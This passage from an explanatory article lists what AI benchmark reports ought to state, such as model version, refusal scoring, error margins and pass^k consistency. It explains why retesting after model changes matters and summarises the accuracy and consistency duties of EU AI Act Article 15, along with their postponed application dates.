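- the model version, prompt, temperature, harness and test date
- what counts as a failure, including how the scorer treats refusals
- the number of questions, wordings and runs
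- accuracy, with a margin of error
- the type of consistency, and the score that matters for the intended use, such as pass^k with its value of k
- how many of the errors were the same wrong answer every time

A benchmark needs a rule for scoring refusals because a refusal can be the right result. Pan and colleagues would count it as a success when a system detects that it lacks support for an answer and passes the case to a person.

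The model version and test date matter because results can soon go out of date. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) tested models on rules such as those for eligibility and insurance cover, and repeated the tests six weeks later with the same prompts and harness. Several results had changed, and GPT-5.4 got all 74 construction-insurance scenarios right, including one it had previously failed. A change can also make a model worse, so Pan and colleagues recommend retesting the affected parts whenever the model, prompt, tools or workflow changes.

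### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act covers "high-risk" systems, which include many used in hiring, education, law enforcement and medical devices. The version adopted in 2024, published on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, requires these systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to "perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle". Providers must state each system's accuracy, and the metrics they used, in its instructions. Systems must also be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies.

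The article sets no minimum score and does not mention consistency across repeated runs or rewordings. The requirement to "perform consistently" most naturally means that accuracy and robustness should not deteriorate over time. A provider could therefore state 90% accuracy for either the fixed-error or the scattered-error model, although the duty to limit inconsistencies might require more of the scattered-error model. The article also requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods, which could fill this gap.

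These requirements do not apply yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that came into force six days earlier postponed them, according to the law firm White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), they will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in listed areas such as hiring and law enforcement, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by then will have to comply only if their design changes significantly, except for those intended for public authorities, which must comply by 2 August 2030.
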